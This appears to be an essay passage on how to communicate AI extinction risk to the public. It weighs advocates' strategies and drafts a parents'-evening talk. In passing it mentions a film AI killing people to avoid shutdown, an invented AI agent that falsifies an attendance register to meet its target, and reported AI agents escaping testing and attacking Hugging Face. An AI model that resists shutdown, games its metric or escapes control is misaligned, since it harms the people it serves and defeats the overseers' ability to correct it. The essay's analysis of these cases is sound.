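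The charge that films mislead people is more plausible, though it depends on the film. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a spaceship's computer kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it, which resembles the researchers' argument that an AI system might resist shutdown. The *Terminator* films are best known for armed robots, and people who picture those may assume that the danger comes from hatred, or that they are safe as long as nobody arms an AI. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that films also encourage people to think of AI as humanlike.

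Survey questions about how likely an AI catastrophe is would not reveal this kind of misunderstanding. Researchers could instead have people watch one of the two films and then explain in their own words why an AI system might harm anyone.

### One statement, written three ways

Here is an invented technical statement about misalignment, which is when AI systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend: "A policy optimised against a proxy objective can diverge from the intended objective, and the divergence may become observable only when the system acquires new permissions." The three versions below are illustrations, and the predictions are guesses based on research into other subjects.

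A plain version might be:

> Developers train an AI system to get a good score, but the score is only a rough stand-in for what they want. The system may find a way to score well that they would hate. They may not notice until they let it do more.

More lay readers should understand this version than the original. Because of the easiness effect, they should also feel better able to judge whether it's true, especially if they already distrust AI. Jonas and colleagues' results suggest that they won't necessarily trust the author more. The research on plain language doesn't predict how afraid they will be.

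A version meant to inspire awe might be:

> It took the Earth four billion years to produce a mind that could wonder about the stars. We are trying to build another in a single lifetime. We teach it with a score, and no score can hold everything we love. We may learn what we left out only when the new mind is more powerful than we are.

If McPhetres's results extend to a few sentences about AI, readers should become more curious and more aware of what they don't know. This prediction is shaky because he used videos of nature, while this passage ends in a threat. The passage also adds claims about a mind and a system more powerful than people, which are not in the original. Readers who became more worried might be reacting to those additions.

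A story might star Ruth, the invented school office manager:

> Ruth's school gave an AI agent the job of reducing absences. In the autumn it sent parents friendly reminders, and attendance improved. In January the school let it edit the register. By February the register had shown no absences for three weeks. Ruth was delighted until she walked past a classroom and counted nine empty chairs.

Readers absorbed in the story should raise fewer objections, and they can work out for themselves that the agent was improving the attendance register rather than attendance itself. But the story could also reassure them, because Ruth finds the problem by walking down a corridor and can fix it the same afternoon. A reader might remember the story for years and still see no reason to fear a superintelligence, whose mistakes people might be unable to notice or undo.

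## The dispute over how to warn people about AI

People who agree that superintelligence could end humanity disagree about how to tell the public. Some want to state the danger outright, some would start with jobs and children, and some recommend speaking calmly and offering a remedy. Other commentators think the public already hears too much about extinction.

To see what their advice means in practice, imagine that Leila, a retired nurse, has two minutes to speak at a parents' evening at Ruth's school. Leila believes that if companies built a superintelligence soon, there would be about a one in ten chance that it killed everyone. Her first draft is short:

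> AI companies are trying to build a superintelligence. If they succeed, we will all die.

### Saying it outright

MIRI (2024) made blunt warnings its official policy. It wants governments to stop the development of the most advanced AI worldwide, and it expects politicians to pass laws that strong only if they understand that everyone, including their own children, would otherwise die. It also believes that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them. It complained that many people at other organisations agree with MIRI in private but soften the message in public.

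In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares gives four reasons to lead with extinction rather than job losses or AI-assisted terrorism. Leading with those problems is dishonest for someone who considers them secondary, and listeners notice when an argument doesn't quite make sense. The officials he has met respond better to the worry about extinction. Rules that deal with deepfakes or terrorism won't stop companies from building a superintelligence. And there may not be time to introduce the public to the subject gradually.

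A representative of the Existential Risk Observatory has also argued that people have a right to know. A reader of the group's study of warnings objected to measuring success by how many people had "a new nightmare to stress them out". The representative replied that nobody should decide for others what is good for them to know. The representative had found a talk on the subject stressful but never regretted it, and knew nobody who wished they hadn't heard about climate change in the 1990s, though people who do wish that may not tell a campaigner.

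Soares's evidence that bluntness works comes mostly from officials and other prominent people. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he describes a dinner at which guests who were worried about AI said only that it might help Iran produce nuclear material. A politician there replied that he feared a superintelligence would wipe out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. Soares also asked about seven national security professionals to endorse his book. Five praised it strongly, one had reservations and one had no time. He admits that most politicians and most people who work in AI declined to comment. This is decent evidence that some experienced officials will take a blunt warning seriously, but they aren't typical voters, and the extinction message came last when Trippenbach and colleagues asked Americans to choose between messages.

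Campaigners have also drawn opposite lessons from the defeat of SB 1047, a California bill that, in Soares's summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it. One of its drafters concluded that a milder bill might have survived. Soares concluded that the bill was already too mild to make sense, because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. He accepts that the outcome fits both views. Under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a commenter asked whom a stronger bill would have won over, since AI companies and investors had lobbied against even the weak one.

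A more basic objection is that being honest doesn't determine what a speaker should mention first. Leila could give an entirely truthful talk about job losses. Soares would presumably reply that if extinction is her real reason for speaking, the parents will misunderstand her, and may wonder why someone so alarmed is asking for so little. That is a good argument against hiding her main reason, but it doesn't apply to someone who is most worried about jobs.

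Honesty also rules out Leila's first draft, which claims near-certainty when she believes one in ten. As one commenter pointed out, a speaker can be open about the danger without believing the title of Soares's book. So she rewrites it:

> AI companies are trying to build a superintelligence. I think there's about a one in ten chance that it would kill us all, and I don't want them to take that chance.

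### Starting with jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues would expect many parents to stop listening at this point. They argue that governments respond to voters on issues that voters rank highly, and that officials and lobbyists decide the rest. Campaigners who want strict rules for AI therefore have to get voters to rank it higher, and the best way to do this is to appeal to worries people already have. In the five countries they surveyed, 57 per cent of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships, while 69 per cent of parents worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI.

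The difficult step is from these worries to policies that would make extinction less likely. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that public anger over suicides linked to chatbots could lead governments to adopt four measures that would also be useful against larger dangers. How useful they would be depends on the details:

| Measure | Use against a chatbot that harms a child | Use against a superintelligence |
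| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety tests before release | Could catch a model that encourages self-harm | Useful only if the tests look for loss of control and happen early enough |
| Independent audits | Check what the company claims about child safety | Useful if auditors can inspect models the company hasn't released |
| Legal liability | Lets the family sue | Discourages smaller disasters, but nobody could sue after extinction |
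| Transparency and protection for whistleblowers | Reveals complaints the company ignored | Could give governments an early warning |

OpenAI's agents escaped during testing and attacked Hugging Face, so a law that only required tests before release would not have prevented the attack. To reduce the risk of losing control of AI, legislators would have to regulate what companies do with models internally, and a parent who is angry about a chatbot has no particular reason to ask for that.

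All four measures also come from the example of suicides. Trippenbach and colleagues give no comparable example for jobs, even though messages about jobs did best in their experiment. Voters who fear for their jobs are likely to want retraining, better unemployment benefits or a tax on automation. A tax might slow the spread of AI a little, but none of these policies would make a superintelligence safer. The most popular theme therefore seems the least connected to extinction.

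Trippenbach and colleagues accept that the step isn't automatic. Governments might stop at age limits for chatbots, and opponents might dismiss the whole campaign as a moral panic. They compare AI with environmental policy, in which separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually became one political cause, but they call the comparison "a heuristic, not a prediction". Their best defence is that a government with no AI auditors and no testing laws would find it even harder to deal with superintelligence.

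They go too far in calling public mobilisation around everyday harms "necessary". By their own account, officials and other elites decide policy on issues the public ranks low, so persuading those elites directly, as MIRI tries to do, might also work. Researchers could test the disputed step by giving people a message about jobs and then asking whether they support a compulsory wait before a company uses one AI model to build the next. If support were no higher than among people who hadn't read the message, that would be evidence against the strategy.

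Leila does care about jobs and children, so she can honestly mention them first, provided she doesn't stop there:

> Some of you may worry about what AI will do to your job or your children. I worry about that too, but I came because AI companies are trying to build a superintelligence, and I think there's about a one in ten chance that it would kill us all.

### Keeping calm and offering a remedy

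In January 2026, Amodei advised avoiding "doomerism", acknowledging uncertainty, and making rules that cause as little collateral damage as possible. He uses the word "doomerism" to mean thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way, and in particular believing that doom is inevitable. He calls that belief false and self-fulfilling, presumably because people who think doom is inevitable won't try to prevent it.

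He also argues that exaggeration backfires. He says some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and the resulting backlash left AI risk polarised and gridlocked. The timing fits, but the same essay also offers a rival explanation. AI is worth trillions of dollars a year, he writes, and so much money makes even the simplest restrictions hard to impose. Politicians might therefore have lost interest in AI risk even if the warnings had been more measured.

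Soares objects to cautious language because it can conceal how bad the speaker thinks things are. He thinks the word "risks" suggests something unlikely. If a car were speeding towards a cliff, he writes, it would be cowardly to suggest discussing "gravity risks" when the passengers need to hear "STOP". Amodei's essay is open to this criticism. He imagines a national security official describing advanced AI as possibly the most serious threat ever, yet he says nothing in the essay is meant to communicate "certainty or even likelihood". A reader could finish it without knowing how worried to be, and might suspect that this ambiguity suits Amodei because his company builds the technology.

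In Amodei's defence, a person who is uncertain should sound uncertain. He rejects the argument that training will inevitably make AI systems seek power, because he thinks real models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives rather than a single goal, and his tone follows from that belief. He wrote in January that stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger could justify much more significant action, and after AI agents attacked Hugging Face, he asked for limits on the pace of development. He changed his mind for a reason he had named in advance, which makes his caution more credible, although a critic could reply that he waited until after an attack.

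A calm speaker still needs a remedy the audience can believe in. When 80,000 Hours announced its video about the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, it promised that the video "doesn't end in despair" and linked to a page of next steps, such as building skills and looking for opportunities to help. That suits a student choosing a career better than it suits Ruth. Leila adds something a parent could do that evening:

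> Governments could stop companies from building it until they can show it's safe. I've brought a letter asking for that, if you'd like to sign it.

She should include this remedy only if she thinks it might work. Offering one she considers hopeless would mislead the parents as much as exaggerating the threat.

### Is talk of extinction itself the problem?

In 2023, *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive," they wrote in an editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). They argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru has questioned the motives of people who invest heavily in AI and then warn that it could destroy us. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But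 Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport blames the "eccentric way" a small group of companies is pursuing AI, rather than progress in AI itself.

These critics claim that the danger is speculative and, separately, that talking about it serves the companies. Both claims could be true, but a warning that helps a company can also be correct.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than talk of extinction does. They also point out that the governor who vetoed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophes, signed others about deepfakes. They concede there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from an AI system's training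 data might do nothing to prevent extinction. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so he has a stake in the answer.

They also argue that frightening the public is risky for a company because it invites regulation. This argument is less convincing because some regulation favours large companies, a complaint David Sacks made about Amodei's plan.

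The philosopher Huw Price answers the charge of speculation by arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we should take it seriously. He borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who observed that emergency departments accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack.

Price proposes the accident rate of commercial airliners as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that threatens the whole species. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, that rate is roughly one accident per ten million flights. The median AI researcher's estimate of 5 per cent is 500,000 times higher. The comparison is rough, because the airline figure is a risk per flight and humanity would build its first superintelligence only once. But even if Price's limit were a thousand times too strict, 5 per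 cent would still be 500 times too high.

An obvious objection is that this reasoning could justify almost any demand. In the problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. However unlikely he is to be telling the truth, he can always name a reward big enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, so the problem doesn't arise.

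This reply works only if the experts' estimates are meaningful, which people who call the danger speculative may well deny. Price answers that rough estimates are often all we have. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials either, and NASA still had to decide whether to launch. He is right that doing nothing is also a choice. However, his rule shows only that somebody should take the danger seriously, and a government could do that by quietly funding research. We would need a further reason, such as the public's right to know, to conclude that campaigners should alarm people.

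Price's argument is also risky to use as a script. A commenter on Soares's post observed that people are constantly told to care about something improbable because the consequences would be huge, and have learned to ignore this argument. Soares thinks speakers who believe the danger is substantial do a lot of damage by using it. Leila believes the chance is one in ten, so she has no reason to say "even if it's very unlikely".

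### Fear that informs and fear that manipulates

A frightening message informs people if it gives them reasons they can check and leaves them about as afraid as the speaker thinks the evidence warrants. It manipulates them if it works by bypassing their judgement, for example by hiding that many experts disagree. Soares similarly wants speakers to ask whether they have conveyed how dire they think the situation is, rather than whether they have caused as much concern as they can.

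A true statement can still fail this test. The word "murder" in Drew Spartz's video title came from a real research paper, but he chose it to get clicks. Leila could check herself by asking whether she would be comfortable telling the parents why she chose each sentence. She could easily explain that she mentioned their children because extinction would include them. It would be harder to explain showing photographs of those children while describing how everyone might die, since the photographs would add fear but no information.

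The parents also came to hear about their children's schooling, not the end of the world. Leila could say at the start what she will talk about, so anyone who wants to can step out. This respects the right to know without forcing the subject on someone who is already struggling with it.

The response a speaker recommends to the danger also matters. Newell Street's *On AI Doom* argues that the beliefs of the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home were not far from those of many leading figures in the field. If so, speakers can't prevent violence just by avoiding unusual opinions. They can, as Amodei does, reject the idea that no action is too extreme when humanity's fate is at stake. They can also point people to peaceful action.

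### Persuasive arguments and convincing ones

Suppose Leila is most convinced by the argument that a superintelligence would resist being switched off, but a friend tells her that parents respond better to stories about terrorists using AI to make a virus. If lives are at stake, sticking with the argument that convinces her most may seem self-indulgent.

Choosing arguments only by their effect is a problem because bad arguments also work. AI Impacts' dummy argument about music had more effect than two of its real ones, so a campaigner who cared only about results would have had to prefer it to those two.

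In *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, though, a MIRI employee blames high standards for the team's disappointing output over six months, but accepts the trade-off because "Respectability may be overrated, but credibility is not". A bad argument does more harm to an organisation that hopes to be a trusted source for years than to someone who will speak once.

A speaker can tailor a talk to its audience without being dishonest. Leila can choose among the arguments she thinks are sound and use the one the parents will find easiest to follow. If she does fear AI-made viruses, she can talk about them, as long as she also says that they aren't her main worry.

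### Stating doubt and disagreement

Soares suspects that people who know the field well often convey too much doubt. They have spent years arguing about whether the chance of disaster is 25 or 90 per cent, so when a politician asks how bad things are, they sound unsure about everything. He would rather they began with what they are confident of, for example, that companies are building superintelligence with very little idea of what they're doing.

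A commenter on Soares's post thought it was a mistake to present a belief as obvious to an audience that doesn't share it, because listeners may wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or takes them for idiots. The commenter signals which claims are easier to accept, starting with "AI is a huge deal" and later presenting "the AI might want to take our stuff" as something people may reasonably question. Soares agreed that speakers should take account of what their listeners believe. The two pieces of advice are compatible, since Leila can be firm about wanting companies to stop and still admit that many informed people disagree with her about the danger.

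Numbers make disagreement easier to express, but they can also mislead. A book review reposted by Currier (2025) cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 per cent overall and 9 per cent among those who had thought a lot about the question. Thinking about the danger may make people more worried, or worried people may spend more time thinking about it. Leila could truthfully quote either figure, but quoting only the 9 per cent would hide the lower overall figure, which most parents would want to know.

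The lower figure might reassure some listeners, as it may have done in AI Impacts' survey. The speaker should still give it, because reporting what experts think only when it is frightening uses the experts to scare people.

Soares argues that disagreement among experts is a bad sign, because it suggests that the field has come this far without understanding what it is making. This is a good reason not to treat a lack of consensus as proof of safety, but experts would also disagree if the evidence for danger were weak.

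### Who should speak

Company leaders know things about their models that outsiders can't, and Amodei thinks those closest to the technology should begin by telling the truth about it. But in the Seismic Foundation's survey, 42 per cent of people thought AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33 per cent thought they did.

Soares has written a sentence that he would consider courageous if a company leader said it and believed it. The leader would say that nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence, that he is trying to build it anyway because he expects to do it better than his rivals, and that ideally governments would shut down all the companies, including his own. A listener might still despise the leader, but would at least know what he believed.

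Separating evidence from interpretation would help. Companies could publish their test results and incidents, and independent researchers could explain what these mean and what governments should do. Price advises people not to dismiss an expert just because the message is unwelcome, and to ignore attacks on a messenger's motives unless they bear on whether the advice is credible. A financial interest does bear on credibility, so an independent check is worth more than a company leader's promise to be honest.

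A campaign that the public associates with one person also depends too much on that person. In 2024 MIRI was looking for spokespeople other than Yudkowsky, partly because his time and energy were limited. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research going back to the 1940s which found that conversations with respected people in their own communities influenced voters most. If the same is true of warnings about AI, a retired nurse might persuade some parents whom a famous scientist couldn't, although she would have to be open about how little she knows first-hand.

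Leila's final version takes about a minute to read aloud:

> I'd like to talk about whether AI could kill us all, and you're welcome to step out if you'd rather not hear it. I'm not an AI expert, and nobody is paying me. Some of you may worry about what AI will do to your job or your children. I do too, but I came because I'm more worried about companies trying to build a superintelligence, which would be better than the best of us at almost everything. Nobody has built one yet, and I don't think anyone knows how to keep one under control. Researchers disagree about the danger. In one large survey, about half put the chance of something as bad as human extinction at 5 per cent or more. I'd say 10 per cent. I've brought a letter asking governments to stop companies from building a superintelligence until they can show it's safe. I hope you'll read it before you decide whether to sign.

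Trippenbach and colleagues might predict that Leila would get more signatures if she talked only about jobs and children, while Soares might predict fewer. She could find out by trying each version at several schools.
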